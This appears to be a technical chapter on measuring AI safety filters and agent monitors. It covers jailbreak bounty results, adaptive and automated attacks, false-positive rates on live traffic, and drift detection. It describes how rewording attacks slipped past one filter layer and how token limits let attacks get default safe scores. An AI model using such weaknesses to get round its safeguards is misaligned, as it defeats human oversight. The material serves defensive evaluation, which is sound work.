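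### What an average over languages hides

Papers often report multilingual results as a single number. *CREST* (2025), which presents a filter, reports one score for each benchmark, pooled across all its languages. Pooling can hide opposite changes in different languages. TS-Guard's false-positive rate fell by 2.2 points on Swahili requests and rose by 1.8 on Amharic ones, but the pooled change was only −0.2 points.

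An average can also rise while some languages stay unprotected. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, from a keyword list to recent multilingual filters, on hate speech in eleven languages. The more capable systems were better at telling hateful messages from harmless lookalikes in nine of the languages, but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. The researchers therefore want developers to report the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages.

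The measured gap between the best and worst languages tends to be too large in small tests. Suppose a filter blocks exactly 90% of harmful requests in each of ten languages, and the tester uses 200 separate requests per language. Chance alone puts the best and worst results about 6.5 percentage points apart on average. With 2,000 requests per language, the expected gap falls to about 2 points.

Reporting the gap for only one kind of error can also mislead. A filter that recognises almost nothing in a language will rarely block harmless requests in it, so speakers of that language may appear to be treated most fairly. A release gate should therefore limit both kinds of error for each language and compare each translated set with its originals, using the paired test described for other altered requests.

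## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the filter

In the tests described so far, testers prepare every altered request before they run the filter. A real attacker can send one request, see whether the filter blocks it and write the next one based on the result. A prepared set of mutations therefore understates what a persistent attacker can do.

If a filter sometimes fails, an attacker who makes enough attempts will probably get through even without learning anything from them, and one who learns from each verdict will usually need fewer. In a stored test, a blocked request counts as a pass for the filter, and nobody tries the variant that the request might have suggested.

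Stored attacks that a program produced by trial and error may not be adapted to the filter being tested. *GuardrailAgent* tested its multi-stage filter on prompts from several such programs. The filter caught every prompt based on two well-known fixed templates, but only 70% to 77% of those from PAIR, the automated attack that Maiorano also used. PAIR had tuned its prompts to the chat models behind the filter, not to the filter, so an attacker who could also see the filter's verdicts would probably get more through.

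### Replayed attacks, automated search and paid testers

Developers can replay attacks saved from earlier tests, run a program that searches for new ones, or pay people to attack the system.

| | Replayed attacks | Automated search | Paid testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | very low once the attacks exist | computing, which grows with the number of attempts | fees or bounties and weeks of work |
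| Repeatability | every version gets the same requests | same procedure, but usually different attacks | low, because people and their experience change |
| Meaning of a null result | the filter blocks these attacks | this program failed within its budget | these people failed with this time, pay and set of questions |

Replaying saved attacks is the best way to compare many versions of a filter. Cunningham and colleagues compared probes and classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges saved from human attacks, all by testers whose attempts had never been used as training data. Their best probe let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. None of the attackers had been working against that probe, so the figure doesn't show how many attacks would succeed if they had been.

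An automated search sends a request, scores the result, changes the request and repeats until it succeeds or reaches a set limit. The search in *GuardrailAgent* allowed up to 20 rounds for each of 1,440 prompts, or up to 28,800 checks. A full check costs about $0.006, so the filter's checks would cost at most about $173 in total. A developer could afford that after every retraining. In Anthropic's tests, by comparison, the maximum bounty for a single human attack was between $25,000 and $35,000.

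A search for attacks can also appear to find nothing because the grader failed to recognise a success. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which measures the cost of breaking different companies' models, checked its automatic grader against human labels. The grader missed 21 of 85 successful attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A low count of successes most needs checking for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but the samples for those models contained no successful attacks, so the check couldn't measure how many the grader would miss.

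### Paid testers against four Anthropic filters

Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to find universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on most questions in a subject instead of just one. The testers got access to a protected model and eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each question, a language model made a checklist of important details from the answers of a model without safeguards. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability, the paper's term for the serious breaches described earlier, only if it produced at least half as many of these details as the unguarded model did, on more than five questions. The count therefore leaves out an attack that worked on five questions, although most people would call that a serious failure.

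The table shows the results for the four systems. The last three read the answer together with the request. The intervals are calculated from the published counts.

| System | Attempts | High-risk finds | Finds per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Single exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
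| Two-stage exchange filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system, with probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The intervals use the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur at a steady rate. If μ is the expected number of finds, the chance of seeing none is e^(−μ) and the chance of seeing exactly one is μe^(−μ). For the final system, the upper limit is the μ at which one find or fewer would have a probability of only 2.5%:

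e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.025, so μ ≈ 5.57

Dividing the upper limit by 198 thousand attempts gives 0.028 finds per thousand. The lower limit is the μ at which the probability of one or more finds is 2.5%. That μ is about 0.025, or 0.0001 finds per thousand attempts.

All four intervals overlap, so the ranking is much less certain than the point estimates suggest. Systems can still differ when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is a better test. The first and last systems had 14 finds between them, and the last received 22% of their combined attempts. If both were equally easy to break, the last system would still have had at most one of the 14 finds about 15% of the time. Even with no finds in its 198,000 attempts, the 95% upper bound on its rate would have been 0.015 per thousand, not far below the first system's estimated rate of 0.019.

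The evidence for the general design is somewhat better. The three exchange-based systems together had 8 finds in 993,000 attempts. If these systems were no harder to break than the first system, the first system would have had 13 or more of the 21 finds only about 4.5% of the time.

These calculations all treat the attempts as independent, which they aren't. A tester may spend thousands of attempts refining one idea, which is closer to a single trial than to thousands. On the final system, testers made about 114 attempts per hour of work, based on hours the researchers estimated from the logs. That is nearly two a minute, so scripts probably sent many of them. Two finds may also come from the same person or rest on the same idea. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the intervals show.

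The number of attempts also depends partly on the filter. The researchers counted only requests from users who had more than 5% of their requests refused, to exclude people using the free access for something else. A stricter filter puts more users above that threshold, which adds attempts to the total and can lower the rate of finds.

The conditions also changed between campaigns. Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions and their checklists for practice, and raised the maximum bounty to $35,000. It also stopped deducting attempts from testers' credits. Practice and better pay should make testers more likely to find weaknesses, but free attempts encourage them to make more attempts, which can lower the number of weaknesses found per attempt. The published results don't show which effect was larger. The protected model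 also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, though the researchers expect this to matter little because earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the filter.

The testers' reported hours don't settle the ranking either. Four attacks on the first system answered all eight questions, and took 27 hours on average to find. One attack on the single exchange filter did the same after 100 hours. The one high-risk attack on the final system took 30 hours and didn't answer all eight. (The final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, so it didn't reach this result by blocking large numbers of ordinary users.)

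No bounty hunter found an attack on the two-stage system that answered all eight questions in the required detail. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is the study's clearest evidence that a null result doesn't rule out a successful attack, since paid testers had made more than half a million attempts without finding one. The paper reports no universal jailbreak of the final system, but it doesn't say whether the same experts tried to find one.

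### Measuring the effort of an attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute says it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. If experts can eventually break every system, a developer learns more from how long they take than from whether they succeed. The institute compared two models released six months apart and found a 40-fold increase in the time an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. It reports such increases only for certain models and kinds of request, so this isn't an industry-wide trend.

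Average cost per attack is a poor measure of effort. If a tester spends $9,000 finding one attack and $1,000 producing 199 slight variants of it, the average is $50 per attack, but an attacker starting from nothing would have to spend about $9,000. *AI Security Leaderboard* reports the average and also estimates the cost of finding one universal jailbreak, because an attacker may need only one.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommends that developers first state what their safeguards have to prevent and which attackers they have to stop. Developers then list the safeguards, collect evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments and decide whether all this is sufficient. The evidence can include human attacks, stored tests and automated attacks, and outsiders should either gather or review it. The experts' success against the two-stage filter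 is a good reason to let outsiders do some of the attacking.

The AI Security Institute's later post *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) connects such tests to an estimate of risk. In its example, a developer measures how much effort it takes to get past each safeguard and combines the results. The developer then uses a model of attackers' behaviour to estimate how much misuse the required effort would prevent, given what the AI system can do and who might want to misuse it. This lets the developer set a limit on the estimated risk and respond when a new attack pushes the estimate above it. The weak point is the model of attackers' behaviour, since nobody can run an experiment to find out how many attackers would give up after, say, 30 hours.

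The institute suggests continuous testing or a bounty programme to keep the estimate current after release. A lack of reports is weak evidence that a filter works if outsiders have little reason to send them. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Anthropic's programme for attacks on Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filters accepts reports from anyone and lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing, but it doesn't pay for reports.

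### Getting past one layer

The synonym test in *GuardrailAgent*, described earlier, adapts to only one part of the filter. The test stopped rewording a prompt once it no longer triggered the first check, which looks for similar prompts in a database of known jailbreaks. Prompts that pass this check go to a second one, which compares them with summaries of published attack strategies, and a third stage checks the model's answer.

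Of the reworded prompts, 16.1% passed the first check, 3.3% passed both checks, and 1.4% got a harmful answer. Of the originals, 6.9% passed both checks and 4.9% got a harmful answer. Rewording therefore roughly halved the share that reached the model. Among prompts that reached it, about 42% of the reworded ones got a harmful answer, compared with about 71% of the originals.

The second drop is easy to explain, because some of the original prompts came from programs that had searched for wording that worked on this particular chat model, and swapping in synonyms can stop such prompts from working. The first drop is harder to explain. The paper suggests that rewording weakened the patterns that the second check detects, but that should have made the prompts harder to catch. Repeated substitution may instead have produced odd text that looked more suspicious.

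Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much attacks reduce a model's accuracy. They applied two attacks that had worked against the older pair of filters to a set of difficult science questions and gave the altered questions to Claude Opus 4. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The gap between the two results suggests that an attacker who keeps looking could find a method that reduces accuracy less.

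An adaptive attacker could exceed the 1.4% success rate in *GuardrailAgent*. The search aimed only to lower the first check's score, ignoring the other stages and the model's answer. It also reworded every prompt, including those that already worked. An attacker who kept the working originals would succeed with at least 4.9% of prompts, more than three times as many. A better test would search for attacks that get a harmful answer out of the whole system, and record the stage at which each attempt fails so that the developer knows which layers stop attacks.

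### Rating a bypass

Counting finds treats all high-risk attacks alike, even if one needs an expert for a week and another works the first time for anyone. After outside researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity filters of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposed rating each bypass on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond tools that are already widely available, including weaker AI models.
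- Breadth is the number of different harmful tasks for which the same method works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a real attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the method.

In a July 2026 draft, Anthropic turned these criteria into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The sum of the four scores sets a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the bypass is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

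A bypass's rating can change over time. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The rating would have been high when no other tool could find the flaw, and is zero now that every scanner detects it. The discoverability score can rise, from zero when a bypass is reported confidentially to the full score after it is published. Each recorded rating therefore needs a date and a list of the other tools the reviewers compared.

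Measuring the gain against other AI models has a drawback. If several companies' models give the same dangerous help after a jailbreak, bypassing any one of them adds little to what the others already provide. Each company could then give the bypass of its own model a low rating, and none would have much reason to be the first to fix it.

The Frontier Model Forum published a later version, the Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0, in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it scores four components, very similar to the earlier version's, from 0 to 3. Two measure severity and two measure likelihood. Capability gain again limits the overall rating. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

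Other scales can rank the same bypass quite differently. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the bug-bounty firm 0DIN, describes a score from 0 to 10 that gives 25% of the weight to the share of tested vendors affected and 15% to the share of tested models. A bypass that works on one vendor in five and one model in ten can score at most 6.65, however dangerous the answers are. That makes sense for ranking attacks across the industry, but knowing that other companies' filters held doesn't help a developer whose own filter has failed.

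If the filter lets through a request that it should have blocked under the company's policy, the miss belongs on the list of known faults, even if its severity rating is low. The Forum says that a bypass rated zero may still need fixing through ordinary procedures.

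## Measuring false positives on live traffic

Attack tests measure how well a filter stops people who try to get past it, but a developer also needs to know how often it blocks the majority of users, who aren't trying to. Stored must-allow tests give only a rough estimate, because their results depend on how difficult the harmless requests are. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, one text filter's block rate was 65 percentage points higher on deliberately difficult harmless requests than on ordinary ones, while another's was 9 points higher. A service's false positive rate depends on what its users ask, so the developer has to measure it on live traffic.

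### What the logs record

A filter's telemetry, the records it collects about itself while running, can include the verdict, score, assigned harm category and any user appeal against a block for each exchange. It also needs to include the filter's version and threshold, and the version of the protected model. The model's version matters most for probes, because they read the model's activations. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines probes whose thresholds stay fixed while the model changes, and counts a probe as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. If the log doesn't show which model was running, a developer can't distinguish the effects of a model update from a change in what users ask.

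To label an exchange correctly, someone has to read it and compare it with the company's policy, because none of these entries is a reliable label. The verdict is what the developer wants to check, and the score and category can't confirm it because they come from the same filter. Appeals come from outside the filter, but many wrongly blocked users will reword the request or leave instead of appealing, and some attackers will appeal in the hope of getting a correct block reversed. Appeals also miss the harmful answers that the filter let through, since nobody appeals those.

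### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 10 are harmful. Its filter has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. The filter blocks 9 of the 10 harmful exchanges and about 500 of the 999,990 harmless ones. Only 9 of the roughly 509 blocks are correct, so its precision is about 1.8%.

In general, if π is the share of exchanges that are harmful (the base rate), r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then:

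precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The table keeps the same filter and changes only the base rate.

| Harmful exchanges per million | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 500 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 495 | 95% |

Developers rarely know the base rate of attacks. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against AI-assisted deception, therefore recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, such as payments, where attacks make up a larger share of cases.

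Whether a precision of 1.8% is too low depends on the harm the filter prevents. A company might well accept 500 unnecessary refusals to stop nine people from getting help with a chemical weapon, but it would make little sense to accept that many to block nine insults.

The example also shows why the flag rate can't reveal missed attacks. Suppose a new jailbreak halves the filter's recall. The filter now blocks 4.5 harmful exchanges per million on average instead of 9, and total blocks fall from about 509 to about 504. That drop is hidden by chance variation in the number of wrong blocks, which is about 22 per million exchanges (the square root of 500). Even if users asked the same mix of questions throughout, the developer would have to compare two periods of 190 million exchanges each to have an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

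### Reviewing a random sample

Reviewers estimate both kinds of error by reading random samples of blocked and allowed exchanges. The blocked sample is enough to estimate the false-positive rate well. Almost all traffic is harmless, so this rate is very close to the share of exchanges that are blocked multiplied by the share of those blocks that are wrong.

Suppose reviewers read a random 200 of the 509 blocked exchanges and find 4 harmful ones. They would estimate that about 10 of the 509 are harmful and 499 harmless. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 22 harmful exchanges, or 487 to 504 harmless ones. The false-positive rate would then be between 0.049% and 0.050%, but the precision would be much less certain, between 1% and 4%.

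Missed harm is far harder to estimate. In the example, the filter allowed 999,491 exchanges, one of which was harmful. Reviewers who read 10,000 of these have about a 1% chance of seeing it. If they find no harmful exchanges, the 95% upper bound on the rate of missed harm is about 3 in 10,000, or 300 per million. Since the filter caught 9 harmful exchanges, its true recall could be anywhere from about 3% to 100%.

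Reviewers also make mistakes, which matter much more when harm is rare. If they wrongly label 1 in 1,000 harmless exchanges as harmful, a sample of 10,000 exchanges will contain about ten apparent misses, while the expected number of real misses is 0.01. A second person therefore has to read every apparent miss.

The search becomes more efficient if reviewers concentrate on exchanges that the filter flagged as suspicious but allowed. In a two-stage system, these are the exchanges that the first stage passed on and the second stage cleared. Suppose there are 54,500 of them in a million, and reviewers read 5,450. Each exchange they read represents ten, so each harmful one they find adds ten misses to the estimate. This method is weak at finding attacks disguised so well that they are among the other 945,000 exchanges, which the first stage didn't flag. If reviewers read 945 of those, each harmful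 one they find adds 1,000 misses to the estimate, but they will most likely find none and learn very little.

Running a second filter on the same traffic is another way to look for misses. Suppose people check every block and confirm that the first filter caught 90 harmful exchanges and the second caught 60, with 54 caught by both. The second filter found 54 of the first filter's 90, or 60%. If its 60 catches were also 60% of all the harmful exchanges, there were 100 in total and the first filter missed 10. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

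The calculation assumes that the two filters err independently. If both miss the same well-disguised attacks, the estimate of misses will be too low. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a classifier on jailbreak attempts were less correlated than those of two classifiers. Combining different kinds of filter should therefore give a better estimate, though filters with weakly correlated scores are still not independent.

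### How privacy limits the sample

Reviewers can only sample what they are allowed to read. A company may have promised some customers that its staff won't look at their exchanges, or may delete exchanges after a short time. The sample represents only the remaining traffic. Sharma and colleagues, for example, measured refusals on 5,000 conversations from free and Pro users of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so their result doesn't cover companies that build Claude into their own products. They collected the harmless examples used in training from contractors rather than from live traffic.

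The estimate can be badly biased if the traffic reviewers can't read has a different false-positive rate from the traffic they can. Suppose 80% of exchanges come from consumers, with a false-positive rate of 0.03%, and 20% come from business customers, with a rate of 0.15% because many of them are chemical companies. The overall rate is 0.054%, but reviewers who can read only the consumers' exchanges will estimate 0.03%.

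A company can partly check for this bias without reading anything, by counting blocks for each group of customers. A much higher block rate among business customers would show that the consumer sample doesn't represent them, but not whether the additional blocks were wrong.

Asking users for permission to read blocked exchanges creates a different bias. People who made an innocent request are more likely to agree than people who wanted help with a weapon, so the share of wrong blocks will look too high. Short storage times mainly make it harder to find harmful exchanges that the filter missed. When a company learns about a new jailbreak, it may want to search old traffic for earlier uses, but it can do this only if it still has the exchanges that the filter allowed.

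A language model could also label the exchanges and report only totals, so that no person reads them, but its errors would then determine the result. If it mislabeled 0.1% of harmless exchanges as harmful, it would report about 1,000 apparent misses per million exchanges.

### Exchanges, sessions and users

A false-positive rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but it applies to a single exchange, and people usually have many. If errors are independent, the chance that a session of n exchanges contains at least one wrong block is:

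1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 0.0005 and n = 50, about 2.5% of sessions, or one in 40, would include at least one wrong block. A user with 1,000 exchanges a month would have a 39% chance of at least one wrong block that month.

Wrong blocks are unlikely to be independent, because a user who gets one will often keep asking about the same subject. Suppose 1,000,000 exchanges make up 20,000 sessions of 50, with 500 wrong blocks. If the blocks are independent, they affect about 490 sessions. If each affected session has ten, they affect only 50 sessions, or 0.25%, but those users can hardly work. The rate per exchange is 0.05% in both cases, so developers need to report the rate per session too.

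Results from chemistry suggest that wrong blocks cluster by subject. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons filters on harmless exam questions. The filters blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of school and university knowledge, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of questions for specialists. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the model refused 3.6% by itself and the filters blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the 0.38 percentage points they added on general traffic. A chemist would therefore see far more wrong blocks than the average user would. Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers generally blocked fewer of the exam questions at the same level of robustness, so some of the wrong blocks may be due to the filter's size.

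### A month of shadow deployment

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, meaning that they did not act on its verdicts. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second-stage classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, or about 500 queries per million.

In the paper, the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system would have refused, harmful or not. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, instead describes it as the refusal rate "on harmless queries". Cunningham and colleagues report no human labels for the flagged queries, so how many were flagged correctly is unknown. The flag rate is still useful as an upper limit on the false-positive rate for any filter that does better than chance.

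The paper reports refusal rates on production traffic of 0.073% for the pair of separate filters, 0.038% for the single exchange filter, 0.036% for the two-stage filter and 0.050% for the final system. The final system's rate is higher than those of the two systems immediately before it. But according to an appendix, each rate comes from the first week after that system's deployment, so the rates reflect different weeks and probably different users and models. Differences of a few hundredths of a percentage point could easily come from these changes in traffic. It also isn't clear how this first week relates to the month of shadow deployment.

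It is fairer to compare the two filters on the same traffic. Suppose the old filter flags 730 exchanges in a million and the new one flags 500, with 400 flagged by both. Reviewers then need to read only the 330 that the old filter alone flagged and the 100 that the new filter alone flagged. If they find 3 harmful exchanges among the 330 and 1 among the 100, the new filter made 228 fewer wrong blocks (99 against 327) but caught 2 fewer harmful exchanges. Neither filter's recall is known, because nobody has counted the harmful exchanges that both missed. But the developer only needs the difference between the filters to choose one, and those shared misses don't affect it. The difference in recall is still very uncertain, because it is based on only four harmful exchanges.

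### The older system's 0.38%

Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's flag rate of 0.05% with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the original system. Anthropic's summary of their paper makes the same comparison and calls it an 87% drop. But Sharma and colleagues and Anthropic's announcement first reported the 0.38% as an increase in refusals over the same model without filters, not as a total.

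Several published figures describe versions of the older design, and they measure different things.

| Figure | Version | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | first prototype, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | approximate share of Claude.ai traffic refused |
| 1.74% | improved version with the prototype's rules | approximate false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic |
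| 0.38 points | improved version for chemical weapons only | increase in refusals over the model alone, in 5,000 conversations |
| 0.073% | version rebuilt for the 2026 paper, for all four kinds of weapon | share of production queries refused |

The 87% drop comes from comparing the third figure with the new system's flag rate, but the two differ in ways that bias the comparison in opposite directions. The third figure is an increase, so it leaves out blocked requests that the model would have refused anyway, while the flag rate includes them. This makes the older system look better than it would on the newer measure. But the older figure is per conversation and the newer one is per query. If a typical conversation contained eight queries and errors were independent, 0.05% per query would come to 0.4% per conversation, and the improvement would disappear. Sharma and colleagues don't give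 the average conversation length, so readers can't convert one figure into the other.

The thresholds differed as well. Sharma and colleagues accepted any setting that added at most 0.5 percentage points of false positives on multi-turn WildChat conversations and at most 5% on single-turn ones. Cunningham and colleagues set their rebuilt version to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. This stricter limit, rather than better classifiers, may explain much of the fall from 0.38% to 0.073%.

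The best available comparison is between 0.073% and 0.050%, because both are shares of production queries. This is a drop of about 32%, though the comparison assumes the two periods had similar traffic.

### What a shadow test misses

In a shadow test, users never find out that the filter would have blocked them, so the developer can't see whether they would have reworded the request, given up, complained or moved to another company's model. The number of wrong flags may also differ from the number of wrong blocks a live filter would produce. Someone with a harmless question about pesticides may continue the conversation for ten more exchanges, and the shadow filter may flag all eleven. With a live filter, that person might have stopped after the first block, or tried the same question in five different wordings and been blocked five more times.

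Attackers also behave differently during a shadow test because they can't adapt to verdicts they don't see. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the filter will work once they start probing it. If an older filter is still active, the new one can't be tested on answers that the older filter has cut off.

A shadow test also doesn't check whether blocking works. It would have recorded the software fault described earlier as a success, because the filter flagged the answer. Developers can observe delivery faults and users' reactions only after they turn blocking on, which is a reason to start with a small share of traffic.

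### False alarms from agent monitors

Safety monitors for agents read the record of a task, including the agent's tool calls and their results, and raise an alarm if something looks unsafe. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined 510 alarms from four pairings of a monitor with a public test set. In 239 of them, the agent had done nothing unsafe. The share of false alarms ranged from 39.4% (43 of 109) for StepGuard to 57.9% (44 of 76) for Granite Guardian.

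This figure is the share of alarms that come from safe cases, which is one minus the precision, although Yan and colleagues call it "a high false-positive rate". Calculating a false-positive rate also requires the number of safe cases in which the monitor raised no alarm.

Two other studies of agent monitors report enough to compare the two quantities. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on 503 safe and 497 unsafe records. AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B had a recall of 88.9% and a precision of 59.2%, so it raised about 746 alarms, 305 of them on safe records. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors on data in which 8.1% of cases were unsafe. The last row of the table shows the invented filter with 10 harmful exchanges in a million.

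| Monitor | Unsafe share of cases | Recall | False-positive rate | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 49.7% | 88.9% | 61% | 41% |
| LLMJudge | 8.1% | 95.4% | 5.6% | 40% |
| StaticGuard | 8.1% | 86% | 78% | 91% |
| Filter in the example | 0.001% | 90% | 0.05% | 98% |

Almost the same share of AgentDoG's and LLMJudge's alarms are false, but AgentDoG is about eleven times as likely to flag a safe case. It matches LLMJudge on the first measure only because half of its test cases were unsafe. *StepShield* calls 8.1% a realistic base rate of unsafe cases, but the rate is probably much lower in many services. If one case in 1,000 were unsafe, about 98% of LLMJudge's alarms would be false, even with no change to the monitor.

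The share of alarms that are false also varies a lot between test sets. Yan and colleagues ran two of the monitors on a third set, Agent-SafetyBench, where only 638 of 4,054 alarms (16%) were false. For AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B, the share was 9% there and 45% on the set used in the main experiment. So the range of 39.4% to 57.9% describes those monitors on those test sets, and a company can't use it to predict how many false alarms it would get from its own agents.

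In Agent-SafetyBench, more than half of all the false alarms were about unsafe information or misinformation. Of the alarms in that category, 54% were false, compared with 9% of those about harmful or vulnerable code. A developer who logs the category of each alarm can find a problem like this by reviewing a modest sample, and then correct the rules for that category without weakening the others.

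The monitors' scores were almost no help in finding the false alarms. Of the 510 alarms, Yan and colleagues took the 5% in each group that the monitors rated least risky. Of those 27 alarms, 12 were false, and a random choice would have found between 12 and 13. Raising the threshold would have removed roughly equal numbers of true and false alarms.

Yan and colleagues trained a separate model to rank alarms, with likely false ones first. They trained it on unlabelled alarms and on 40 records per group that had set off no alarm and that people had confirmed as safe. Such records are easy to collect, but they are a poor guide to false alarms because the monitor classified them correctly. The method tries to correct for this difference. On average over three training runs, nearly 23 of the 27 top-ranked alarms were false, about twice as many as when alarms were ranked by the monitors' scores.

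Sorting the alarms helps reviewers clear a backlog, but the alarms they read are no longer a random sample. About 84% of those 27 alarms were false, compared with 47% of all 510. A developer who used the sorted list to estimate the share of false alarms would get a figure almost twice the true one, so reviewers also have to read some alarms drawn at random.

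## Detecting a change in a live filter's performance

Reviewed samples show how often a filter errs in one period. Drift is a later change in the traffic or the system that makes earlier test results misleading. Nobody labels live exchanges as they arrive, so developers watch signals that a program can record and bring in reviewers when a signal changes.

A false alarm is an alarm that goes off when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the time or number of exchanges between a change and the first alarm after it. A more sensitive monitor has a shorter delay but more false alarms.

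### Three causes of drift

The signals tend to move differently depending on the cause.

| Signal | Different users or topics | New attack that the filter misses | Fault in the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | often moves | stays still | usually falls |
| Distribution of scores | usually moves | moves only if the attack is common and its scores are unusual | often moves, sometimes with many identical or missing scores |
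| Languages and lengths of requests | often move | usually stay still | stay still |
| Time-outs and empty verdicts | stay still | stay still | often rise |
| Stored deny tests | pass | pass | some fail |

Suppose a chat service becomes popular with chemistry students. The filter works as before, but it gives more requests a high score and blocks more of them. Its false-positive rate has changed because the mix of users is different.

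A new attack that gets past the filter is much harder to see. It has almost no effect on the flag rate, as the earlier example of a new jailbreak showed, and the stored tests still pass because they contain only older attacks. (A wave of attacks that the filter recognises does raise the flag rate.)

A fault changes how the filter handles requests, while the requests themselves look the same. If the filter stops blocking, deny tests fail. If the software blocks everything when the filter breaks, the flag rate rises and must-allow tests fail instead.

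To tell a change in traffic from a change in the system, a developer can rerun saved exchanges from an earlier period through the live filter. If their scores are the same as before, the traffic has changed. Scores are more informative here than verdicts, because a harmful request whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.55 is still blocked at a threshold of 0.5.

### Stored tests on the live service

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sells a filter called AI Security for Apps that sits in front of a customer's AI application. On 27 October 2026, the filter intermittently failed to detect unsafe topics. *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (Cloudflare, 2026) shows that the company was investigating at 16:31 UTC and had marked the problem as identified by 16:34, without naming a cause. A Wyomissing Area School District status page (2026), which tracks Cloudflare's incidents, lists this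 one as resolved on 27 or 28 October. The page doesn't give the cause or the fix, so it isn't clear whether Cloudflare restored an earlier version or repaired the current one.

Stored deny tests can catch such a fault if they run often enough. In another Cloudflare incident, on 26 May 2026, the company's AI Gateway failed to scan some prompts correctly for confidential data. Pingoru's *AI Gateway Prompts not scanned for DLP* (2026) reports that the incident lasted 21 minutes. An hourly test would have had about a 35% chance of running in that time, while a test every five minutes would have run at least four times.

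Detecting an intermittent fault also requires several tests per run. If the fault affects 10% of requests at random, a run of five deny tests has a 41% chance of catching it, and a run of twenty has an 88% chance. Four runs of twenty would almost certainly catch it.

The tests have to take the same route as users' requests, or they may miss a fault in the software around the filter. They also have to be excluded from the traffic statistics, because twenty deny tests every five minutes add 5,760 blocks a day, and the service in the earlier example had about 509 blocks in a million exchanges.

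Some faults affect harmful requests more than harmless ones. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested reasoning models as filters with a limit on output tokens. If a model reached the limit before giving a verdict, its answer was empty and the software assigned a default score. With a limit of 16 tokens, three models from OpenAI and Google each gave no valid score in 100 attempts.

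OpenAI's o3 gave valid scores for half the harmless prompts at 46 tokens, but needed 117 tokens to do so for half the harmful prompts with an attack added. With a limit of 80 tokens, a harmless test request would probably work, but most of the attacks would get only the default score and pass the filter if that default counts as safe. The attack prompts were also longer, so their harmfulness may not explain the difference. A live check should still include requests the filter should deny, and the software should record an empty verdict as an error.

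### Comparing scores with a reference period

To detect changes in traffic, a monitor can compare recent filter scores with scores from a period that reviewers have checked. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does this in four steps:

1. Save the scores from the reference period.
2. Collect the most recent scores, for example the last 100.
3. For every possible score x, calculate the share of scores at or below x in each group.
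4. Take the largest difference between the two shares and raise an alarm if it exceeds a limit.

In symbols, the monitor calculates

D = max |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

over all x, where F is the share of scores at or below x. If 90% of reference scores but only 70% of recent ones are 0.2 or lower, D is at least 0.20.

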